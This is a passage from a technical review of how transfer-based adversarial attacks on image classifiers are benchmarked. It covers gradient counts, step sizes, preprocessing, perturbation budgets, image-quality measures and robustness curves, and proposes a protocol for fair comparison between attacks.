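Both rankings can be correct. Mixing without scaling appears weak when every attack uses five copies, while the full Admix attack, which probably uses many more copies than DI, beats it. Neither benchmark compares the full attack with DI at an equal number of copies.

### Iterations and step size

Zhao and colleagues plotted each attack's success on unseen models against the number of steps. The momentum attacks MI, NI and PI reached their best results within about ten steps, and more steps sometimes lowered their success, even against the ViT and the defended PubDef model. Input-transformation, feature and source-model attacks needed more steps to level off. Zhao and colleagues therefore used 10 steps for the momentum attacks and 50 for the other iterative attacks in their main tests.

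If every attack stops after ten steps, the comparison favours attacks that improve quickly. TransferAttack uses ten steps for all untargeted attacks, and Li and colleagues use 100. Adding momentum probably helps the transformation attacks in TransferAttack improve faster, but a result at only one stopping point can't show whether they would have kept improving.

The ranking of two attacks can depend on how many steps they run. NI and PI both compute the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image. NI moves ahead along the total of all past gradients, and PI only along the most recent one. NI did better in the first few steps and PI did better later, so a researcher could make either look better by choosing when to stop. Plotting success rate against the number of steps would show both results.

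The step size limits how far an attack can move the image in a given number of steps. With a budget of 16/255, ten steps of 1/255 can change a pixel by at most 10 levels, which leaves more than a third of the budget unused. Wang, Ge and colleagues use steps of 1.6/255, so ten steps can reach the full budget. When the number of steps changes, the step size may have to change too.

### Counting gradients

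The number of gradients an attack computes for each image gives a common unit for steps and copies:

$$G = T \times N \times M$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of input copies and $M$ the number of source models. Over ten steps, VT with 20 copies computes 200 gradients and DI with one copy computes 10, so VT uses 20 times as much computing. The table gives the gradient count for several settings.

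| Attack and setting | Steps | Gradients per step | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| MI-FGSM on four source models | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| FIA as Zhao and colleagues ran it | 50 | 1, plus 30 at the start | 80 |
| Li and colleagues' strongest combination | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Admix with 5 scales and 3 pictures | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| VT with 20 copies | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| DI as Zhao and colleagues ran it | 50 | 5 | 250 |

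FIA computes its 30 extra gradients only once, to find out which features matter, so it needs much less computation than an attack that averages gradients over 30 copies at every step. Comparing the two attacks only by number of copies would hide this difference.

An attacker can split the same total number of gradients between copies and steps in different ways. With 200 gradients, they could run DI with 20 copies for ten steps, four copies for 50 steps or one copy for 200 steps. The fairest comparison gives each attack the same total and uses the split that works best for it.

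A gradient takes longer to compute on a large network than on a small one, so counting gradients works best when both attacks use the same source network. Generators use gradients in training but not during the attack. If training takes ten million gradients, that comes to 10,000 per picture for an attacker with 1,000 pictures but only ten per picture for an attacker with a million.

The amount of computing may not matter to a transfer attacker, who can prepare the images in advance and take as long as they like. The relevant comparison is then between each attack's best result after it has stopped improving. But a researcher who wants to know whether a new idea makes better use of the same gradients needs to compare attacks that use equal computing. A curve of success against $G$ serves both purposes, and Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend that future papers report the computing each attack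 needs.

### The loss layer and other tuned settings

Anyone attacking intermediate features has to choose which layers to attack. Zhao and colleagues tried several groups of layers in the source model and always got the best results from a middle group. The last group did much worse, probably because its features are too specific to that model. A researcher who attacks the middle layers with a new method and the last layers with an older one would mostly be measuring the difference between layers.

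Settings like these may also explain why the benchmarks disagree about FIA. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, FIA fooled the undefended ViT 61.8% of the time and MI-FGSM 31.4%. In TransferAttack, the rates were 12.6% for FIA and 14.5% for MI-FGSM. Zhao and colleagues ran FIA for 50 steps on middle layers without momentum, whereas TransferAttack runs it for ten steps with momentum, and possibly on a different layer. Neither paper varies these settings one at a time, so the cause is unclear.

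Researchers usually spend more time tuning their own attack than the older ones, which biases the results. To compare the attacks fairly, they should try as many settings for the older attacks as for the new one. Li and colleagues removed this bias by tuning the settings of each attack for each source model, on 500 images that they did not use in the final test.

### Weights

The same architecture can have several sets of parameters, or weights, from different training runs. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used software library, has updated its ResNet weights to ones trained with stronger data augmentation. They report that the newer networks are more robust and recommend using the newer weights.

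The way a source model is trained can have a large effect on transfer. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their plain ResNet-50 source with DSM, a ResNet-50 trained on another network's output probabilities with mixed images, success on DenseNet-121 rose from 79.6% to 95.7%. Zhang and colleagues found that strong CutMix training alone made a source much worse.

Different ResNet-50 weights may also explain why the two benchmarks disagree about MI-FGSM, though neither paper tests this. Both ran the attack for ten steps from a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 55.8% on Inception v3 and 31.4% on the ViT, while TransferAttack gives 37.4% and 14.5%. The choice of images should have lowered Zhao and colleagues' rates, because they kept only pictures that all four of their convolutional networks labelled correctly, which are probably harder to attack. Researchers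 should name the exact weights, since "ResNet-50" alone does not fully describe a source model.

### Preprocessing

Before Li and colleagues' benchmark, many researchers sent attack images straight to the target network or only resized them. Deployed networks usually have their own preprocessing. The standard preprocessing for ResNet-50 resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224, which discards about 23% of the area and any perturbation in it. Resizing also blends neighbouring pixels, so it weakens fine-grained patterns most.

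In Li and colleagues' test with I-FGSM images, this preparation raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, so the attack succeeded about an eighth less often. They advise attackers to resize images for the source model without cropping them.

Preparation matters most for a comparison if it weakens one attack more than another. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) measures how much an attack's apparent effect depends on how the tester handles the input image. It studies face recognition, where a system compares numerical descriptions of faces by their cosine similarity. The attack's apparent effect on that similarity differed between protocols by 0.034 to 0.047 for MI-FGSM, depending on the perturbation budget, by 0.019 to 0.029 for TI, and by at most 0.011 for DI. DI already rescales the image at random during the attack, so its perturbations are less sensitive to the scaling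 done in preparation. If classifiers behave similarly, tests that skip the target's preparation overstate the strength of MI-FGSM more than that of DI.

### File format

Attack software usually stores pixel values as decimals, while ordinary image files store whole numbers. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that several studies test the decimal versions, which an attacker couldn't upload as ordinary image files. They recommend saving images as PNG or JPEG files before testing them.

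PNG stores whole-number pixel values exactly, so the only loss comes from rounding the attacked image. Ten I-FGSM steps of 1.6 levels leave a pixel 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 levels from its original value. If the original value was a whole number, rounding moves the pixel by at most 0.4 levels, which should matter little with a budget of 16 levels.

JPEG discards fine detail, and some researchers use it as a defence. It can also push a pixel beyond the budget, so PNG is better for comparing attacks under a strict limit. JPEG makes sense if the test is meant to imitate uploads to a service that compresses pictures, as long as both attacks go through the same compression.

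### Newer attacks that lose to older ones

Unequal comparisons can make a field's progress look faster than it is. TransferAttack's table of gradient-based attacks lists 21 attacks after VMI-FGSM, the version of VT with momentum. Ten of them have a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM's 52.7%, including AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%. Wang, Ge and colleagues see this as a sign that the original papers made unfair comparisons.

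The pattern also appears among input transformations. The authors describe DI as the first attack of this kind, and it averages 49.6%. Three later ones, ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock, average between 39.7% and 41.8%. ATTA and LPM also need more preparation than DI, because ATTA trains an extra network to find the most harmful transformation and LPM searches for a mask to cover parts of the image.

However, the comparison with VMI-FGSM also involves unequal amounts of computation. VT normally computes about 20 gradients per step, while AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM only change how the attack uses the gradient and, as described, need one per step. They should be compared with MI-FGSM, which also computes one gradient per step and averages 38.3%. AdaMSI-FGM scores 1.6 points higher than MI-FGSM, and AI-FGTM scores 2.0 points lower. These attacks still look like little or no progress, but the shortfall of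 13 to 16 points against VMI-FGSM exaggerates how poor they are.

Some of the newer attacks might also do better with other settings. The benchmark uses one source model and ten steps for nearly all of these results, which could put attacks designed for another source model or more steps at a disadvantage. Other newer attacks clearly improved on VMI-FGSM, with MEF reaching 77.5%.

### What is a fair baseline?

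Researchers disagree about what to compare a new attack with once settings such as the number of steps and copies are equal. Zhao and colleagues compare attacks within a family, each reduced to its core idea. Wang, Ge and colleagues also recommend comparing attacks within a family, but they add momentum to most attacks by default. Li and colleagues instead add each idea to the strongest combination of existing techniques they can find.

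The reason to compare core ideas is to identify what causes an improvement. If a new transformation is tested together with momentum, scaling and 20 copies, it is hard to tell from the success rate how much the transformation contributed. An attacker can usually combine attacks from different families, so whether a new loss beats a new transformation is often the wrong question. Comparing attacks within a family shows whether a new method can replace an older one that does the same job.

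The argument for comparing attacks in a strong combination of techniques is that attackers will use everything available. Li and colleagues searched through combinations of input transformations and momentum on ten source models, with one input copy per step and a budget of 8/255. The best combination adds noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses PI momentum. It reduced the targets' mean accuracy to 42.42%. Replacing PI with NI or MI made almost no difference (42.45% and 42.46%). Adding SI or Admix weakened the attack slightly, and they suspect that scaling or mixing, on top of dropping patches, distorts the image too much.

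Many ideas that looked good on their own did not improve this combination. The table shows the targets' average accuracy after attacks from a ResNet-50, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. MoreBayesian retrains the source model so that the attacker can use many slightly different versions of it.

| Idea | With plain I-FGSM | Improvement in points | With the strong combination | Improvement in points |
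|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | | 35.7% | |
| SGM | 72.6% | 15.2 | 32.0% | 3.7 |
| FIA | 68.5% | 19.3 | 38.2% | −2.5 |
| NAA | 70.3% | 17.5 | 38.0% | −2.3 |
| RFA | 47.5% | 40.3 | 43.0% | −7.3 |
| DRA | 48.6% | 39.2 | 51.1% | −15.4 |
| LGV | 74.8% | 13.0 | 31.8% | 3.9 |
| MoreBayesian | 63.4% | 24.4 | 27.1% | 8.6 |

RFA and DRA improved plain I-FGSM by far the most, but both weakened the strong combination. LGV gave the smallest improvement with I-FGSM but the second largest with the combination. Someone who tested only with I-FGSM would have recommended the wrong source model to an attacker.

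*Season* (2026), which tests a method for refining the gradient, shows the same effect on a smaller scale. With a ResNet-50 as the source model and a budget of 16/255, the method improved MI-FGSM by 2.2 points and the stronger DI-FGSM by 0.9. With a DenseNet-121 as the source, it improved MI-FGSM by 1.1 points and lowered DI-FGSM by 0.3. The choice of starting attack mattered much more, since plain DI-FGSM was 13.8 points ahead of plain MI-FGSM with the ResNet-50. At 8/255 with the same ResNet-50, however, the method helped DI-FGSM slightly more than MI-FGSM.

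Zhao and colleagues found that the order within a family hardly changes after adding DI or MI. This can be consistent with Li and colleagues' results, because Zhao and colleagues added one technique at a time, while Li and colleagues' combination contains five. Two attacks in a family can also keep their order even if neither improves on the combination. Averaged over all ten source models, NAA left the targets less accurate than FIA did, both with I-FGSM (72.65% against 80.07%) and with the combination (42.60% against 54.14%), but the combination alone left them least accurate, at 42.42%.

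A strong combination is a demanding baseline, but it can lead researchers to undervalue a good idea. Li and colleagues used the default settings for each part of the combination, and scaling might help if the attacker dropped fewer patches. The combination also goes out of date, since it was the best of those they searched in 2023 and TransferAttack now includes much stronger single attacks such as OPS. The approach doesn't work for generators, which have no attack loop to add the other techniques to.

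Comparing core ideas gives better evidence about why an attack works. A claim that a new attack is the strongest available also requires a test with a strong combination of techniques, because an attacker gains nothing from an idea that existing techniques make redundant. Papers often make both claims, so they often need both tests.

### A protocol for comparing two attacks

A researcher with a new attack could proceed as follows.

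1. Fix the test images, the perturbation budget and the target models before seeing any results. Choose several source models of different types and record the exact weights of each. If some targets are defended, include a defended source, since Fenaux and colleagues found that allowing one made the attacker's expected damage 2.15 times as large on ImageNet.
2. Find the closest older attack and reduce both attacks to the idea that distinguishes them. For a mixing attack, for example, the control is the same attack with the weight of the added picture set to zero.
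3. Tune both attacks on separate images, trying the same number of settings for each. This includes the step size, the feature layer and the strength of any transformation.
4. Record success after 10, 50, 100 and 200 gradients per image, and continue until both curves level off. Let each attack divide the gradients between steps and copies in the way that worked best in tuning.
5. Add the new idea to the strongest current combination, then run the combination without the idea but with the same number of gradients. The difference is what an attacker would gain.
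6. Save every image as a PNG file, reload it, check that it is still within the budget, and pass it through each target's own resizing and cropping.
7. Publish each target's error without an attack, the result for each image, and the computing time. Other researchers can then test whether a small difference is more than chance.

The protocol could also settle the question about Admix. The experiment would compare DI, SI, mixing alone, and mixing with scaling, each with 5 and 15 copies and with and without momentum, for 16 runs in total. At 50 steps, the runs would take 8,000 gradients per image, or about four and a half hours for 1,000 images at 500 gradients per second. If DI still beat the full Admix attack with 15 copies each, then Admix's lead in TransferAttack probably came from its extra copies. If Admix won, Zhao and colleagues' low ranking of Admix would apply only to mixing without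 scaling.

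## How much of the success comes from the size of the perturbation?

Researchers who study transfer attacks have mostly allowed changes of up to 16/255 since the 2017 competition, but Li and colleagues' benchmark, TA-Bench, uses 8/255. RobustBench tests ImageNet models at 4/255 and CIFAR-10 models, which take smaller images, at 8/255. Developers of defences used to aim higher, and three of the ImageNet defences in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) were meant to withstand 16/255.

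### The same attacks at two budgets

In July 2026 Wang, Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to generate seven attacks at perturbation sizes of 16/255 and 4/255, on 500 images that every network in the experiment had labelled correctly before the attacks. The first three results columns below are averages over an undefended ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. The last column shows how often the targeted version worked on the ResNet-50 itself.

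| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 | Chosen label on the source, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 73.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 64.4% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 61.8% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

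When the perturbation budget was cut to a quarter, OPS's transfer success rate fell to a fifth of its earlier value. But all seven attacks still succeeded at least 94% of the time on their source model. The linear estimate of transfer predicts a drop like this, because it implies that a quarter of the budget raises the target model's loss by a quarter as much.

The drop might be less steep on ordinary images. In the TransferAttack benchmark, OPS fooled a ViT 90.6% of the time and a Swin 96.3%. The rates here were 65.0% and 67.2%, also from a ResNet-50 at 16/255. The selection of images is probably part of the reason, but the two tests may also have used different weights.

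Some attacks lose much more of their success than others when the perturbation is smaller. Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests on undefended models at 8/255 instead of 16/255. On DenseNet-121, the success rate of GAPF, a generator attack, fell from 99.6% to 93.5%, but the rate of CDTP, another generator attack, fell from 99.2% to 45.4%. At 16/255, CDTP was the best attack they tested against the ViT, with 82.1%. At 8/255 its rate was 15.9%, and it beat only six of the other 24 attacks. Zhao and colleagues write that their findings still hold at the smaller budget. That may be true of the general pattern, but it isn't true of the ranking on the ViT.

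Generator-based attacks have a second budget, which limits the perturbation during training. When Zhao and colleagues varied this training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 for GAP, its success rate at a test budget of 16/255 changed by about 25 percentage points. A training budget between 8/255 and 16/255 worked best at every test budget, even small ones, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

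### Does a large budget just damage the image?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks at 16/255 may succeed because they damage the image. A large enough change spoils a picture's content, and many networks then misclassify it even if they share no particular weakness. On this reading, part of a 71.9% success rate comes from making the pictures worse.

In their own test, PGD scored 6.2% with the same budget and source, so being allowed to change every value by 16 levels does little by itself. What matters is the pattern of the changes. At that budget, PGD images made using an adversarially trained Swin scored 78.5% on four ordinary networks. Only the source differed between the two PGD results, though Wang, Zheng and colleagues present the higher score as a sign that the protocol overestimates transfer.

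Some patterns may make an object unrecognizable to any network, and a large perturbation budget allows such patterns. Adding the perturbation made for one photograph to another would help show whether this explains an attack's success. If the success rate hardly changes, the pattern does general damage or works as a universal trigger, whereas a sharp drop would mean the attack had found something specific to the first photograph. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tables include no such control.

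Zhao and colleagues found that momentum and input-transformation attacks spread the wrong labels fairly evenly over the classes, while the other kinds pushed many images into a few classes with rich textures, such as "brain coral" and "jigsaw puzzle". There is no obvious reason why merely obscuring the object would produce these labels so often, so the network seems to be reacting to a texture that the attack added.

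### Hitting a chosen label

Targeted attacks are a stricter test because merely damaging the image would produce a particular label out of a thousand only about 0.1% of the time. OPS's targeted success rate of 11.7% is far higher, so some of its perturbations steer other networks toward the chosen label. The gap between that and its untargeted rate of 71.9% can't be attributed entirely to damage, because causing a chosen label is also much harder than causing any wrong one.

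The other attacks' low targeted rates are hard to interpret. AWT and BFA mostly failed on the ResNet-50 itself, so there was little to transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list ten steps for their attacks on classifiers, targeted ones included, and targeted attacks usually need many more. The TransferAttack benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues gives them 300 steps, with the same budget and a ResNet-50 source:

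| Attack | Any wrong label, seven unseen undefended models | Chosen label, same models | Chosen label, HGD | Chosen label, highest of the other four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 79.3% | 15.1% | 22.8% | 0.3% |
| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 25.9% | 27.5% | 0.1% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% | 86.8% | 2.9% |
| Everywhere | targeted only | 54.0% | 56.3% | 2.1% |
| M3D | targeted only | 61.9% | 80.2% | 3.5% |

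STM mixes the image with copies in other artistic styles, and L2T learns which transformations to combine at each step. Everywhere, which is designed for targeted attacks, puts the chosen class in many regions of the image. M3D trains a generator against two classifiers at once.

Wang, Ge and colleagues call Everywhere the state of the art among the input transformations, but L2T, which they list as an untargeted method, did better by more than 20 percentage points. L2T's 77.6% success rate is also the best evidence here against the view that these attacks succeed just by damaging the image, because most of its perturbations carried enough information about the chosen class for networks of quite different designs to recognise it.

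The two columns for undefended models come from runs of different lengths, because the untargeted attacks had only ten steps. On one transformer, Visformer, L2T's targeted attack produced the chosen label 93.6% of the time, but its untargeted attack caused an error only 88.0% of the time. Every targeted hit is also an error, so the two rates can't come from the same set of images. With equal steps, the gap between targeted and untargeted rates would probably be wider.

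Four of the five defences almost never gave the label the attacker chose. The fifth, HGD, did so about as often as an undefended network. Two other attacks in the benchmark are exceptions. SVRE, an ensemble attack, scored 18.1% against NRP, and OPS appears to have scored 45.2% against the adversarially trained model, 25 points more than against VGG-16. No other targeted attack exceeded 0.3% on that adversarially trained model, which mislabels about 39% of images without any attack. The OPS figures for defences therefore seem to include any wrong label, not just the chosen one.

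The near-zero success rates against purifiers come from attacks that ignored the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran targeted PGDTransfer through DDIM at 16/255, and it produced the chosen label on 66.0% of images behind DiffPure and 80.9% on average across eight purifiers. Plain PGD succeeded on 0.0% behind DiffPure. The attacker had the classifier's parameters, as in their untargeted test, but damage to the image can't explain such high success rates for a chosen label.

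### Why robust sources look both good and bad

The perturbation budget may also explain why adversarially trained sources did badly against undefended ImageNet models in Fenaux and colleagues' tests at 4/255, while the robust Swin did well at 16/255.

An attack on a robust source network has to find a change that the network was trained to resist. At 4/255, white-box PGD fooled the robust Swin on 32.4% of images, so the attack usually failed even on its own source. At 16/255, it succeeded on 92.4%. The larger budget lets the attack alter the features that the robust network relies on, and ordinary networks seem to use those features too.

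Other results also show that a robust source is useful against ordinary targets when the attack's budget is well above the budget the source was trained against. Wang, Zheng and colleagues describe transfer from robust to ordinary classifiers at 4/255 as weak, and PGD images from their robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. Zhao and colleagues varied the budget while keeping the source and the targets fixed. With a source trained against 8/255, RFA fooled DenseNet-121 77.7% of the time at 16/255 and 22.7% at 8/255. With a source trained against far smaller changes, its success rate fell only from 99.1% to 92.9%.

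PGD and OPS transferred equally well between robust classifiers at 4/255, but at 16/255 PGD's average success rate was 37.2% and OPS's was 48.5%. The design of the attack therefore seems to be unimportant for this kind of transfer only when the perturbation is small.

### Equal budgets are not equally visible

Two attacks with the same $\epsilon$ can alter a picture by very different amounts. Zhao and colleagues compared them with several measures. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

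$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared change in grey levels. An attack that moves every value by the full 16 levels has a PSNR of 24.05, the lowest possible at 16/255. PGD's 28.1 corresponds to a typical change of about 10 levels and CDTP's 24.2 to nearly 16.

SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two pictures, and is 1 if they are identical. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to them, and is 0 if they are identical. In the table, "RFA (weak)" is RFA from the source trained against very small changes.

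| Attack | Budget | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16/255 | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 79.6% | 21.2% |
| DI | 16/255 | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 99.0% | 36.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 16/255 | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 85.7% | 31.4% |
| RFA | 16/255 | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| RFA (weak) | 16/255 | 27.1 | 0.720 | 0.185 | 99.1% | 63.1% |
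| CDTP | 16/255 | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 99.2% | 82.1% |
| BIA | 16/255 | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.400 | 97.1% | 50.3% |
| GAPF | 8/255 | 30.8 | 0.810 | 0.095 | 93.5% | 22.9% |
| RFA (weak) | 8/255 | 32.0 | 0.858 | 0.086 | 92.9% | 41.6% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks that transfer better may be easier to see. Almost every transfer attack was easier to see than PGD, and the generators, which transferred best, were among the most visible. But visibility and transfer are only loosely related. DI is as hard to see as PGD and did much better on both targets. MI-FGSM changes pixels almost as much as RFA, but fooled the ViT less than half as often. This is more evidence that success depends on the pattern of the perturbation as well as its size.

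The measures also rank the attacks differently. RFA has one of the lowest PSNRs but the highest SSIM, because its smooth changes leave edges and textures in place.

Comparing attacks at different perturbation budgets can be fairer than comparing them all at the same one. RFA (weak) at 8/255 is harder to see than PGD at 16/255 by all three measures, and it had a higher success rate on both targets. The usual table can't show this because it lists every attack at 16/255.

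Zhao and colleagues also had ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples look at 3,000 pairs of attacked images and judge which image in each pair had higher quality, or whether the two were similar. The generators came out worst, in line with the measures. However, the pairs came from only ten photographs, and the judges compared two altered versions with each other. The study ranks the attacks by image quality but doesn't show whether someone scrolling past would notice that a picture had been altered.

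Software can be harder to fool than people. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of the 24 attacks had produced an image. It was right 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing, and it never missed an attack that used a generator.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

A large perturbation budget is easier to justify if the attacker, such as a spammer, doesn't care whether people notice the change. A photograph is still understandable after a change of 16/255, so success rates at 4/255 understate the danger from such an attacker.

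But an attacker with this freedom can ignore the max norm, so the 16/255 rate covers only one of many possible attacks, and probably not the strongest. The rate also can't support the claim, which many papers make at the same budget, that the changes are imperceptible.

Very small and very large budgets also make a benchmark less useful, because it can't rank attacks that all fail or all succeed. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' targeted test at 4/255, six of the seven attacks scored 0.0% on the unseen networks and OPS scored 0.3%. They call this setting overly strict and don't recommend it as a main test. Untargeted PGDTransfer averaged 80.4% at 4/255, 98.8% at 8/255 and 100% at 16/255, where the results can't distinguish between the purifiers. The most informative budget therefore depends on the attack and the target.

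### Success at every budget

Testers can plot the attack success rate over a range of perturbation budgets instead of choosing one. Dong and colleagues made such curves a main measure in their 2020 benchmark, after finding that one defence could be more robust than another at one budget and less robust at a different one.

The curve follows from a single number for each image, the size of the smallest change that fools the model. Writing $d_i$ for that size, robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images that need more:

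$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d_i > \epsilon]$$

An image that the model gets wrong from the start has $d_i = 0$. Here are two invented models and five images, with the smallest change in grey levels:

| Image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 7 |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 60% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 60% | 0% |
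| Average smallest change | 8.8 | 5.6 |

Model B is more robust at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and model A is more robust at 8/255. Both results are correct, but either one alone would mislead a reader about which model is more robust at the other budget.

A minimum-norm attack searches for $d_i$ directly. One common method limits the perturbation size, shrinking the limit whenever the attack succeeds and expanding it whenever the attack fails, so that it approaches the boundary of the region where the model still classifies the image correctly. The size it finds is an upper bound on the true $d_i$, so a better search can only lower the curve. For attacks that need a fixed budget, such as PGD, Dong and colleagues ran a binary search over budgets for each image.

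Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with sets of minimum-norm attacks, keeping the smallest change that any attack in a set found for each image. Over the whole max-norm curve, the largest set came at least as close to the best known result as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 test models, but at the standard budget it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five.

They also ranked 30 robust models at ten budgets each. On ImageNet with the max norm, all ten models moved by at least two places as the budget varied. On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 of 20 moved by at least five. Leaderboards may be less affected than these results suggest, because Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models swap places at a max-norm budget larger than the standard one. Most of the movement probably happens at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images still matters a lot.

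To rank models without picking a budget, they use the area under each curve. They divide it by the area for an imaginary best defence, which on every image does as well as the best real model. The area under a curve equals the average smallest change, so the index for Model A above would be 8.8/9.8, or 90%, and for Model B 57%. The table shows four of their ImageNet models, by first author:

| Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 | Index over all budgets |
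|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Munoz | 53.9% | 75.0% |
| Singh | 53.8% | 83.9% |
| Debenedetti | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Chen | 45.2% | 74.1% |

The first two models differ by one image in a thousand at 4/255 but by almost nine points on the index. The Rodriguez-Munoz and Chen models, the pair whose curves cross, are nearly nine points apart at 4/255 but almost equal on the index.

The index still depends on a choice of budget, though averaging makes this less obvious. It gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest that the imaginary defence can survive, and a few images that need enormous changes can raise a model's score. For someone who worries only about invisible changes, the left end of the curve is the relevant part, and Scionis and colleagues themselves advise checking where along the curve robustness matters. Their attacks all use gradients, so the curves are unreliable for models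 that mask their gradients.

A transfer attacker can't run a minimum-norm search on the target, because that requires checking after each attempt whether the image fooled the target. Testers can still plot transfer success against perturbation size by rerunning the attack on the source at several budgets and trying each set of images on the target. With a generator, this takes little computation because the attacker can clip one output to any budget. Unlike worst-case success, transfer success can fall as the budget grows, because a larger change optimised for the source may occasionally work less well on the target.
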